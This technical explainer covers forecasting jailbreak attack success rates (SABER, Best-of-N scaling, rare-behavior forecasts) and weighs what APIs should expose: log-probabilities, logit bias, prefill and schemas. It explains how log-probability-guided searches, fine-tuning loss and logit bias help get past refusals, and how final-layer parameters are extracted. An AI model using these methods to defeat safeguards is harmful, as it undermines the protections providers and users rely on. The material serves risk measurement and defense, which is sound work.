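Suppose 30% of requests produce a harmful answer within 100 attempts, and $\alpha$ is 0.4. By 1,000 attempts, the remaining 70% is multiplied by $0.1^{0.4}$, or about 0.40, so ASR@1000 is about 72%. If every request had the same risk per attempt, the remaining share would be $0.7^{10}$, or 3%, and ASR@1000 would be 97%. The result is fairly sensitive to $\alpha$, with 0.3 giving 65% and 0.5 giving 78%.

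Even 72% is somewhat high for this example, because the power law is accurate only when the number of attempts is well above $\beta$. A Beta distribution with an $\alpha$ of 0.4 and an ASR@100 of 30% has a $\beta$ of about 70, and the exact average ASR at 1,000 attempts is about 66.5%. Feng and colleagues provide a correction that adds $\beta+(\alpha-1)/2$ to the number of attempts. Applying it to both $n$ and $N$ also gives 66.5%. The correction would have mattered less in their experiments, where the fitted values of $\beta$ were 16 or less.

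SABER needs only the text of the answers, unlike most methods for measuring the risk of a single query, so outside testers can use it on a hosted model. Microsoft's *SABER* Python package implements the method. An earlier paper, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), fits the same distribution to predict how often a model succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts.

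### Why the average follows a power law

In 2024 John Hughes and colleagues introduced Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes many randomly varied attempts at each harmful request, and found that ASR@N rose along a predictable curve:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx a\,N^{-b}$$

This looked odd, because for a single request the chance of getting no harmful answer in $N$ attempts is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially and much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the discrepancy in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by reanalyzing the jailbreaking data on 159 requests and data from models attempting 128 mathematics problems. Each request and each problem followed the exponential curve. The average followed a power law because some requests and problems had such a low chance of success on each attempt that they took a very large number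 of attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ only if the density of the risks near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$. A Beta distribution with $\alpha = b$ has this property, which is why SABER's formula agrees with the observed curve when ASR@N is close to 100%, but the two differ further from 100%. On the 2024 curve with an exponent of 0.4, an ASR@100 of 30% would rise to an ASR@1000 of only 62%.

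Llama 3 8B was the one exception in the data. Its ASR@N rose faster than any power law, and every request produced a harmful answer within the sampling budget. The model had no group of very low-risk requests to slow the rise in the average.

### How accurate SABER was

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three automated attack methods, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. For each combination, they attempted every request 10,000 times at temperature 1 and used the results to calculate the true ASR@1000. They then gave SABER a random sample of 100 of these attempts per request, and repeated this five times. For the baseline, they put each request's observed success rate, $p$, into $1-(1-p)^N$.

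SABER's predictions of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline, a reduction of 86.2%. These figures are from the abstract and results table of version 2, which Feng and colleagues posted in February 2026. The introduction incorrectly gives SABER's error as 1.25 points and the reduction as 89.6%, since the table's 12 rows average to 1.66 and 12.04. A later passage gives errors of 1.8 and 9.4 points for what seems to be the same setting, without explaining the difference.

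The average includes some easy cases. In five of the 12 combinations, the true ASR@1000 was above 98%, which leaves little room for SABER to be wrong. Its largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%. SABER underestimated the rate in nine combinations and overestimated it in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is less safe than overestimating.

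SABER also predicted well with less data. For one combination, it predicted an ASR@50 of 93.1% from ten attempts per request. The true value was 93.3%, and the baseline predicted 70.6%. Using 80 of the 159 requests raised the average error for ASR@1000 from 1.7 to 2.1 points. In a simulation with a fixed budget of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. A tester who has more requests available should therefore add those before making more attempts at each one.

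The formula can also estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a given ASR. With 200 attempts per request, SABER estimated that three combinations would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are short extrapolations, and the effect of a small error in $\alpha$ grows quickly over longer ones. In the 30% example, the anchored formula gives about 73,000 attempts to reach 95% if $\alpha$ is 0.4, and about 20,000 if it is 0.5.

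### Rankings that reverse with more attempts

Against GPT-4.1-mini, attack A did better than attack B on the first attempt, but attack B was ahead after 15 attempts and well ahead after 1,000.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted $\alpha$ | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Fitted $\beta$ | 0.44 | 2.14 |
| ASR@1 implied by the fit | 27% | 15% |
| ASR@1000, measured | 75% | 93% |

The fitted distributions explain the reversal. With both parameters below 1, attack A's distribution peaks at both ends, so the attack works almost every time on some requests and almost never on others. Attack B has a modest chance on most requests, so repetition helps it more. Angell and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two target models, so a ranking of attacks or models needs to include the number of attempts.

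### Requests that never produce a harmful answer

SABER's formula always approaches 100% as $N$ grows. If some requests can never produce a harmful answer, ASR@N levels off below that. Feng and colleagues give an extended formula for this case, in which $\pi$ is the share of such requests:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}\right)$$

A risk of exactly zero normally requires something outside the model, such as a filter, a fixed schema or top-p truncation. A hosted service may well have one of these, but 100 attempts can't distinguish a risk of zero from a risk of one in 100,000. Both formulas can therefore fit the data about equally well and still give very different forecasts for a million attempts.

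The Beta assumption passed Feng and colleagues' statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. But the test compares the assumption with the counts that testers observed, and long forecasts depend on risks too small to show up in those counts. The experiments also used strong attacks, with an ASR@1000 of at least 72% in every combination. SABER's accuracy is unknown for plain requests to a well-defended model, where most risks may be below one in 10,000.

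### Forecasting the worst of many queries

SABER predicts what happens when users make more attempts at the same requests. A deployed service also receives far more distinct requests than any test contains. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts tests of thousands of examples with services that may process billions of queries a day. A few of those queries may have a much higher query risk than any in the test.

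Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a way to predict how high the largest of these risks will be. They convert each test query's risk, which they call its elicitation probability, to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher risk gives a higher score. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above $\psi$:

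$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. If $t_n$ is the query risk at that score, then

$$-\log t_n \approx A\,n^{-c}$$

with $A = e^{b/a}$ and $c = -1/a$, which is positive because the line slopes downward. Suppose the risk at the top 1% of a test set is $10^{-8}$ and at the top 0.1% it is $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved as $n$ went from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a risk of about 1% and the worst of 100,000 a risk of about 10%. (These numbers are invented and steeper than most real cases would be.)

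The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the draws come from. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share above a high score is nearly linear in that score. The theory doesn't determine which type applies to query risks or how many queries a tester needs before the line becomes straight. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type by analogy with the scaling laws of language-model training, so the evidence for their choice is mainly the accuracy of the forecasts.

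### The accuracy of these forecasts

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model without safety training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then measured the probability that four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, would reply with one particular harmful sentence. This method needs token probabilities but no sampling, and it doesn't count other wordings of the same information.

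They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000, and in one test for 500,000. They also tested 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants, measuring how often the model picked a power-seeking or similarly undesirable option in a multiple-choice question. The baseline in the table fits one bell curve to all the scores, including the low ones. An error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

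| Forecast | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst risk among many dangerous queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of dangerous queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any harmful answer if each query is sent once | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst risk among many system prompts | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of worst risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten, which is the figure given in Anthropic's summary. Errors were generally smaller with larger test sets.

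Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method's forecasts of the worst dangerous query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. In a separate test, Jones and colleagues found that the forecasts were slightly too high, increasingly so as they extrapolated further.

A smaller test came closer to measuring query risk in the usual sense. It sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a certain keyword. The average forecast error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had a risk above 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The results were good partly because the forecasts were shorter, covering at most 10,000 queries, and because the risks were higher, leaving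 less room for errors of several orders of magnitude. Checking for a keyword is also a crude way to identify harmful answers, since a refusal that mentions the keyword would count as harmful.

### One person retrying and many people asking once

The risk from a given number of attempts depends on whether one person repeats a request or many people each choose their own. In the set where ten requests have a risk of 17% and ninety have a risk of 0.11%, one person who picks a request at random and sends it 50 times has a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If 50 people each pick a request at random and send it once, the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer is 60%.

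The average query risk is exactly right for the 50 people, although it is misleading for one person's repeated attempts. Before picking a request, each of the 50 has the same 1.8% chance of getting a harmful answer, so $1-(1-p)^N$ applies with the average as $p$. The expected number of harmful answers is 0.9 in both cases, but the person who retries usually gets none, or eight or nine if they happen to pick a risky request.

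For a whole service, most requests are harmless. If a share $s$ of $N$ independent requests is harmful and their average query risk is $\bar p$, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-(1-s\bar p)^N$$

With a million requests a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful, and an average query risk of one in 1,000, the service can expect 0.1 harmful answers a day. The chance of at least one is about 10% in a day and 95% in 30 days. At a billion requests a day, the expected number is 100 and the chance of at least one is practically 100%, so the expected number is more useful. The chance of at least one harmful answer is still useful for harms so serious that a single case would be a disaster.

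Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk can be high even when no single query's risk is. A provider that looks only for wordings that work reliably would miss this risk. Conversely, a single wording with a 17% risk adds almost nothing to the total if one person sends it once, but it becomes a serious problem if that person posts it online.

### Where the assumptions fail

All of these formulas treat attempts as independent, which is reasonable for a fixed request sent in fresh conversations at temperature 1. At temperature 0, repeated attempts mostly produce the same answer, so 1,000 of them may be little more likely to succeed than one. Attempts within one conversation aren't independent either, because each answer becomes part of the context for the next. Feng and colleagues generated all 10,000 attempts independently, so their experiment couldn't detect such effects. A determined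 user also learns from failures and rewrites the request, which changes the query risk between attempts and can make a forecast based on repeating the same request far too low.

Judge errors also add up over repeated attempts here. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the measured ASR@1000 was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. This 9.6-point gap is almost six times SABER's average error, so testers may gain more from checking the judge than from refining the forecast.

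Both methods also depend on future requests resembling the test set. Feng and colleagues warn that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe a particular set of requests with a particular attack, model and judge, and that a forecast may not hold if any of these changes. Their set left out copyright requests, which accounted for much of the compliance in Larsen's study. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test how a change in the mix of requests affects the forecast. A small change in the mix can greatly increase the average risk. If the average query risk is 1 in 100,000 and a new kind of request with a risk of 10% makes up 0.1% of the harmful traffic, the average rises to about 11 in 100,000.

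Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the service runs. This would catch gradual changes, but a new jailbreak can spread before the data reflect it.

The formulas also don't account for the provider's response. A limit on retries caps $N$. In the 30% example, a user cut off after 100 attempts never reaches the 72% forecast for 1,000 attempts. If the provider retrains the model or adds a filter, the query risks change, and testers have to estimate the distribution again.

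## Deciding whether to return token probabilities

Log-probabilities can replace many of the answers outside testers would otherwise have to sample. They also reduce the work of finding a prompt that gets past a refusal, and they disclose facts about the model that its owner may want to keep private. A provider therefore has to decide how much of the distribution to return, and to whom.

### What an API can return

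Some APIs return the log-probability of each generated token, and others also return the most likely alternatives at each position. An API could return a value for every token in the vocabulary, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) knew of no production model that did when they wrote *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for 5 to 20 tokens per position.

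Returning only the chosen token's log-probability still lets the user see how firm a refusal was. In the toy example, the refusing token has a log-probability of −0.018, so the user can work out that the other tokens share the remaining 1.8% of the probability. A list of alternatives also shows the most likely of those tokens, and the whole vector shows the rest.

A list of the 20 most likely tokens can cover most of the probability. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, puts such a list at about 0.01% of the distribution for a vocabulary of over 200,000 tokens, but that is the share of tokens, not of probability. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the top 20 tokens had about 82% of the probability on average for a small Qwen model trained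 on mathematics. When a model refuses confidently, they should have nearly all of it. The user also learns that no unlisted token is more likely than the last one on the list.

Log-probabilities can also carry information about the input that the answer leaves out. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They trained linear classifiers to predict other facts about the picture from the logits for that word. The logits of "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that affected the answer, such as blurring. With more logits, the classifiers could also predict the object's size and material when the question hadn't mentioned them. Some of this information remained in the top 20 logits alone.

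A user who sends a picture already knows what is in it. The leak matters more when the input contains something the user can't see, such as a developer's system prompt. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues used token probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts.

### The cost to refusals

Log-probabilities show how close a model came to answering, even when every visible reply is a refusal. Suppose the answering token has a probability of 0.01% with one wording of a request and 0.02% with another. Someone who sees only text would need about 235,000 replies to each wording for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the API returns the token's log-probability, one request per wording may be enough, because doubling a probability raises its logarithm by 0.69, while rounding moved the gap in Yuan and colleagues' example by only an eighth of a logit. Searching for a prompt that gets an answer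 is much easier when each failed attempt shows whether it came closer than the last.

In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that automated searches guided by log-probabilities got past the refusals of several leading chat models on nearly all of 50 test requests.

First-token probabilities are an imperfect signal of whether a model will refuse, because a response that opens differently is often still a refusal, as Howard and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-7B. With a reasoning model, the probabilities for the first visible token also vary between runs, because they depend on the sampled chain of thought. Withholding log-probabilities doesn't remove the signal entirely, because people can still estimate it by sampling many responses and counting refusals, though this costs much more.

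Fine-tuning services can disclose the same thing by another route. They let a customer train a copy of the model on example answers, and many report the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in an example:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A loss of 0.5 per token on a 20-token answer means the model gave that answer a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%. A provider that removes log-probabilities from its chat API but reports the loss on single examples therefore still reveals some of the same information. In 2025 Andrey Labunets and colleagues showed that a commercial service's loss values could guide a search for prompt injections, which are texts that make a model depart from its developer's instructions. Customers need the loss to see whether training is working and when to stop, but an average over many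 examples is usually enough for that.

### What log-probabilities disclose about the model

Carlini and colleagues found that API users could learn a model's hidden width. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The hidden width is the number $d$ of values in the hidden state, the internal summary from which the model computes its logits. Width tends to grow with a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

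The last step of a typical model multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$, with one row per token and one column per hidden value. The resulting logit vector is a weighted sum of the columns $w_1$ to $w_d$:

$$z = Wh = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_d w_d$$

Only the weights $h_1$ to $h_d$ depend on the prompt. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, each logit vector has 100,000 entries, but all the vectors lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions. For example, with three tokens, a width of 1 and the single column (2, −1, 3), every logit vector is a multiple of that column, such as (4, −2, 6), so the first entry determines the other two.

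To find a model's width, a researcher collects logit vectors for many prompts. If the width is 4,096, each of the first 4,096 vectors will normally point in a direction that the earlier ones don't cover, and every later vector will be a combination of those. Rounding makes this slightly inexact, so the researcher computes singular values, which measure how far the collection extends in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. They attribute the missing dimension to the model's normalization step.

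Log-probabilities serve as well as logits here. Each is a logit minus a number that all the tokens share:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Subtracting the average from each vector removes the shared number.

The vectors also determine $W$ up to an unknown $d \times d$ matrix. For any invertible matrix $G$, the pair $WG$ and $G^{-1}h$ gives the same logits as $W$ and $h$, so the two pairs can't be told apart from any number of logits. The method recovers only this last layer because the earlier ones aren't linear.

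### What the researchers recovered in 2024

The APIs of the time returned only a few log-probabilities, but users could apply logit bias to change which tokens appeared in the list and assemble whole vectors over many requests. Carlini and colleagues tested this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
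|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at 4,096 and put the cost of the estimate at under $1,000. Their evidence is less exact than that figure. They collected nearly 6,000 vectors, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They chose 4,096 because designers traditionally use powers of two, and suggested that about 500 corrupted outputs could explain the excess. That is plausible, but two of the four Llama widths that Carlini and colleagues list, 5,120 and 6,656, are not powers of two.

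According to a blog post by Carlini's group, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the group notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited how users could combine log-probabilities with logit bias, which made the method much more expensive but not impossible. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* reported that logit bias still affected the output but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user reported that the API now returned the top 20 tokens instead of the top five. If these reports are right, OpenAI blocked the cheap way to extract the final layer while returning more log-probabilities than before.

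A list of 20 log-probabilities still leaks minor details about the model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the number format of a model's logits from a single response. Coarse formats can represent only certain values, so the researchers looked for a single number that, when added to all 20 log-probabilities, would produce values the format can represent. GPT-4 appeared to use 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared to use the 16-bit format BF16. Their blog post, *precision extraction*, calls this a relatively minor leak and acknowledges that outsiders can't verify the results.

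None of this comes close to copying a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, and Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits of openness outweighed the harm.

An owner may worry more about competitors who train their own model to imitate the outputs, but text seems to be more useful for this than log-probabilities. Nie and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer this gain to a copy of the original model. Training the copy on the trained model's top log-probabilities for mathematics prompts recovered 12% of the gain, compared with 56% for its full logits and 96% for its written solutions.

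This result comes from one small model on one task, and the student started from the same weights as its teacher, so the percentages may not carry over to other cases. But a provider that sells a model's text output can't prevent others from copying the model's abilities just by withholding token probabilities.

### Uses in ordinary products

Classification is the simplest use. A developer who wants to sort customer messages can compare the probabilities of the possible labels without parsing a written answer. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, adds up the log-probabilities of each label's tokens to get a score $L(y)$, then rescales:

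$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{L(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{L(y')}}$$

Rescaling two labels that score −0.7 and −2.3 gives 83% and 17%. The paper presents the rescaling as a way to make labels of different lengths comparable, but rescaling doesn't change their ranking, so a long label can still be at a disadvantage. A list of the 20 most likely tokens is usually enough for single-token labels. Longer labels require the API to score text that the model didn't generate.

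The developer can then send doubtful cases to a person. This works best if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the labels it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Developers shouldn't assume that it is, since OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that post-training made the model's calibration worse. They can measure calibration on their own data and correct any errors, but only if they have the probabilities.

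The same probabilities can help detect errors within a longer answer. A name or date with a low probability is worth checking. But the probability may be low only because there are several ways to write the same thing, such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" in the Feynman example, so this method produces false alarms. It also misses errors to which the model gives a high probability.

### Checking that a provider serves the model it claims

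The result of a refusal test may no longer hold if the provider later changes the weights, the number format or a hidden system prompt, and customers may not hear about the change.

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to notice. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the top log-probabilities. These vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages. If $\bar a_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$ in one batch of responses and $\bar b_i$ the average in a later batch, the difference over $m$ tokens is

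$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|$$

To judge whether $S$ is large, they pool the responses, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as $S$.

In tests on 290 altered versions of five open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, though changes made with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, were harder to detect. Its overall AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on multiple-choice questions and 0.670 for one that compares sampled text. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so the method's clearer advantage is its price. At GPT-4.1's rates, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the multiple-choice test and $146 for the text comparison.

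The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, but couldn't confirm any. Of four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or show whether refusals changed, but testers can use it to decide when to rerun the refusal test.

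Finlayson and colleagues propose a more specific check, based on the subspace that a model's logits occupy. Two different models almost never share a subspace, so it works as a signature. If the logits change but stay in the same subspace, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or only part of the model. If the subspace changes, the provider has probably retrained the final layer too. But this check needs whole vectors, which also reveal the model's hidden width.

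A provider that advertises one model and secretly serves a cheaper one is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that log-probabilities are the strongest signal available in software, sensitive enough to reveal a lower-precision copy. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the advertised model to compare against, and a determined provider can still evade the check. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that a dishonest provider could recognize unusual test queries and send only those to the real model. A request consisting of "x" would be easy to recognize.

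Auditors of open-weight models no longer need returned log-probabilities. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) score a service's answers on their own copy of the model and check whether too many are improbable under that copy. They first fit a temperature so that a provider's ordinary serving choices don't count as fraud. On real services, a few hundred requests were enough to detect a provider that replaced the model in 10% of cases, and the API charges came to cents. This weakens the auditing argument for returning log-probabilities, but only for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody outside the company can score a closed model's answers this way.

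### Estimating rare harms from outside

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model will reproduce a particular 50-token passage. If each token has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the passage has a probability of $0.8^{50}$, or about one in 70,000, so the tester would have to sample about 70,000 answers on average to see it once. With token log-probabilities, the tester can instead add the 50 values to get the log-probability of the passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses this method to calculate how likely a model is to repeat its training data in a given number of attempts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) does the same for books and gets all the log-probabilities for a passage in a single pass through the model.

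Jones and colleagues' figures for a fixed harmful sentence are of this kind, and give only a lower limit on the probability of the harm as a whole.

However, the tester needs log-probabilities for text that the model may never write. OpenAI's API once returned them for text in the prompt, but the company removed that option in 2023. If an API returns log-probabilities only for generated tokens and their top alternatives, the tester can score the passage's first token if it is among them. Scoring later tokens requires prefill or some other way to supply the earlier ones. Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues suggest outside auditors might one day use, has the same requirement.

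*Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) measures the risk that a model reproduces protected text under realistic conditions, where the tester sees at most 20 token probabilities per position. With those 20, the tester can calculate the exact effect of top-k sampling at any temperature if k is 20 or less, because top-k discards all the other tokens. Without truncation, the effect of a temperature other than 1 depends on a total over the whole vocabulary, most of which the tester can't see, so the tester can only calculate upper and lower limits.

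### Options for limiting the disclosure

| Option | What it stops or makes harder | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Return no log-probabilities | Reading how firm a refusal was; inferring the number format | Label scores, error flags, cheap monitoring, most outside estimates |
| Return only the top few | Seeing unlikely tokens | Scores for unlisted labels; signatures based on whole vectors |
| Round the values or add noise | Inferring the number format; fine comparisons between wordings | Sensitive monitoring; estimates of small probabilities |
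| Keep logit bias from affecting the values | The cheap route to the width and final layer | Restricting the list to chosen labels |
| Give access only to vetted researchers | Anonymous searches | Use in ordinary products; checks by people the provider hasn't approved |

Withholding token probabilities doesn't fully hide them if the API still offers logit bias. Carlini and colleagues could recover whole vectors from the chosen tokens alone, at roughly ten times the cost. Finlayson and colleagues add that the expensive step, finding the subspace that contains a model's output vectors, only has to be done once. After someone publishes the subspace for a model with a width of 4,096, about 4,096 values from any new vector are enough to calculate the other 96,000 or so. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that works without logit bias, although Carlini and colleagues thought that other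 sampling controls might leak the same information.

Returning probabilities for fewer tokens does little to protect a model's refusals. An attacker searching for a prompt that avoids a refusal needs the probabilities of certain opening tokens, which are often among the few most likely. Even the chosen token's probability alone shows how strongly the model favored it over the alternatives.

The effect of rounding depends on whether the provider rounds log-probabilities or probabilities. If it rounds log-probabilities to one decimal place, the toy model's answering token still shows −4.0, or 1.8%. If it rounds probabilities to the nearest 5%, the same token shows 0 and the refusing token 100%, while the two labels in the classification example become 85% and 15%. Coarse probabilities would therefore keep much of their value for products and hide small changes in a firm refusal. This is a guess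 from toy numbers, and a provider would have to test how much the rounding slows a real search. Rounding would certainly make outside estimates less accurate. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 98.2%, the passage has a probability of about 40%, but the rounded values would give 100%.

Fresh random noise is weak protection because users can average it away. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 100 requests reduces it to 0.05. Carlini and colleagues instead tested noise that stays the same whenever a prompt is repeated. More noise made the recovered layer less accurate, but it also makes the values less useful to customers. They found Llama-7B's width just as easily with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so ordinary low-precision serving doesn't provide the same protection. *Caliber* (2026), which proposes a defense against copying a model through its returned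 scores, points out that the same amount of noise in earlier defenses of this kind affects copying differently for different model designs, so engineers have to tune it by hand for each one.

If the concern is model theft, separating log-probabilities from logit bias gives the most protection relative to what users lose. The user in the forum thread could no longer use a large bias to make the list of log-probabilities show only chosen tokens, but most other uses are unaffected. The separation doesn't protect refusals, because someone searching for a prompt that gets past them can read the list without using logit bias.

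A provider that relies heavily on refusals, with few other safeguards, has the strongest reason to withhold log-probabilities from the public. It could still allow some outside testing by giving vetted researchers access. The provider would identify the researchers, log their requests and perhaps return more than it offers the public, such as log-probabilities for text the researchers supply, which estimates of rare harms need most. However, the provider would choose who tests its model, and a small group may test less than thousands of customers would. The provider could also recognize researchers' accounts easily and serve them a different model from everyone else's. Some monitoring therefore has to be done from ordinary accounts. For a closed model without public log-probabilities, this requires comparing output text, which is slower.

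## Deciding whether users may bias, constrain or begin the output

Log-probabilities only show a user how firm a refusal is, but logit bias, schemas and prefill let the user change the output after training has set the model's preference for refusing. All three have ordinary uses, so a provider has to weigh their value to customers against how much they weaken refusals.

### Logit bias

Logit bias adds a number $b_i$, chosen by the user, to the logit of token $i$ before sampling:

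$$p_i = \frac{e^{(z_i+b_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j+b_j)/T}}$$

The bias is zero for any token the user doesn't set a bias for. In the toy model, the refusing token has a logit of 4 and the answering token a logit of 0. Giving the answering token a bias of 5 puts it one logit ahead and raises its probability at temperature 1 from 1.8% to 73%. Greedy decoding picks the answering token every time once its bias exceeds 4, and a smaller bias has no effect on the output.

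Developers use small biases to discourage a word that a model overuses, or to correct a classifier that picks one label too often. They can use very large biases to ban a token or restrict an answer to a few labels.

A real model can open a refusal in many ways, so banning one opening does less than the toy model suggests. If the stock refusal has a probability of 98.2%, refusals worded differently have 1.5%, and answers have 0.3%, then 83% of replies are still refusals after the stock opening is banned. Howard and colleagues found a rate close to this for Qwen2.5-7B when random sampling missed the stock opening.

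Training alone can't prevent a user from changing which of two tokens is more likely, because the gap it creates between their logits is finite and a larger bias reverses it. Training can still affect what follows the biased token. A model that has learned to return to a refusal may do so a few words later, unless the bias also suppresses the tokens used to refuse.

A provider can limit the size of the bias instead. A limit of 100 would have almost no practical effect, since a bias of that size multiplies a token's odds by about $10^{43}$. Lower limits restrict users more, but a user can raise one token and lower another in the same request, which doubles the shift between the two.

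| Largest bias allowed | Answering token raised | Answering token raised and refusing token lowered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 50% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 99.8% |

Limits on bias work much better when the refusal is firm. If the refusing token leads the answering token by 12 logits, a limit of 2 keeps the answering token at about 0.03%, even if the user raises it by 2 and lowers the refusing token by 2. But small biases can add up over a passage. Raising each of ten tokens by 1 can make the passage up to 22,000 times as likely, although the increase is much smaller if most of those tokens were already likely.

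A logit bias limit of 1 or 2 would still let developers discourage a word, but they could no longer ban one or guarantee that an answer is one of three labels. A schema is a better way to guarantee the label.

### Constrained decoding

Many programs need a model's answer in JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* gives the examples of extracting a research paper's title and authors and displaying each step of a math solution separately. Developers can ask for JSON in the prompt, but the model occasionally omits a field or writes invalid syntax, which makes the program fail.

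In constrained decoding, as Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains, the API compiles the developer's schema into a grammar that restricts what the model can generate. At each position, the decoder masks every token that would break the grammar by setting its probability to zero, then rescales the rest. The rescaling is the same as for top-p, but the schema determines which tokens remain, however unlikely they are.

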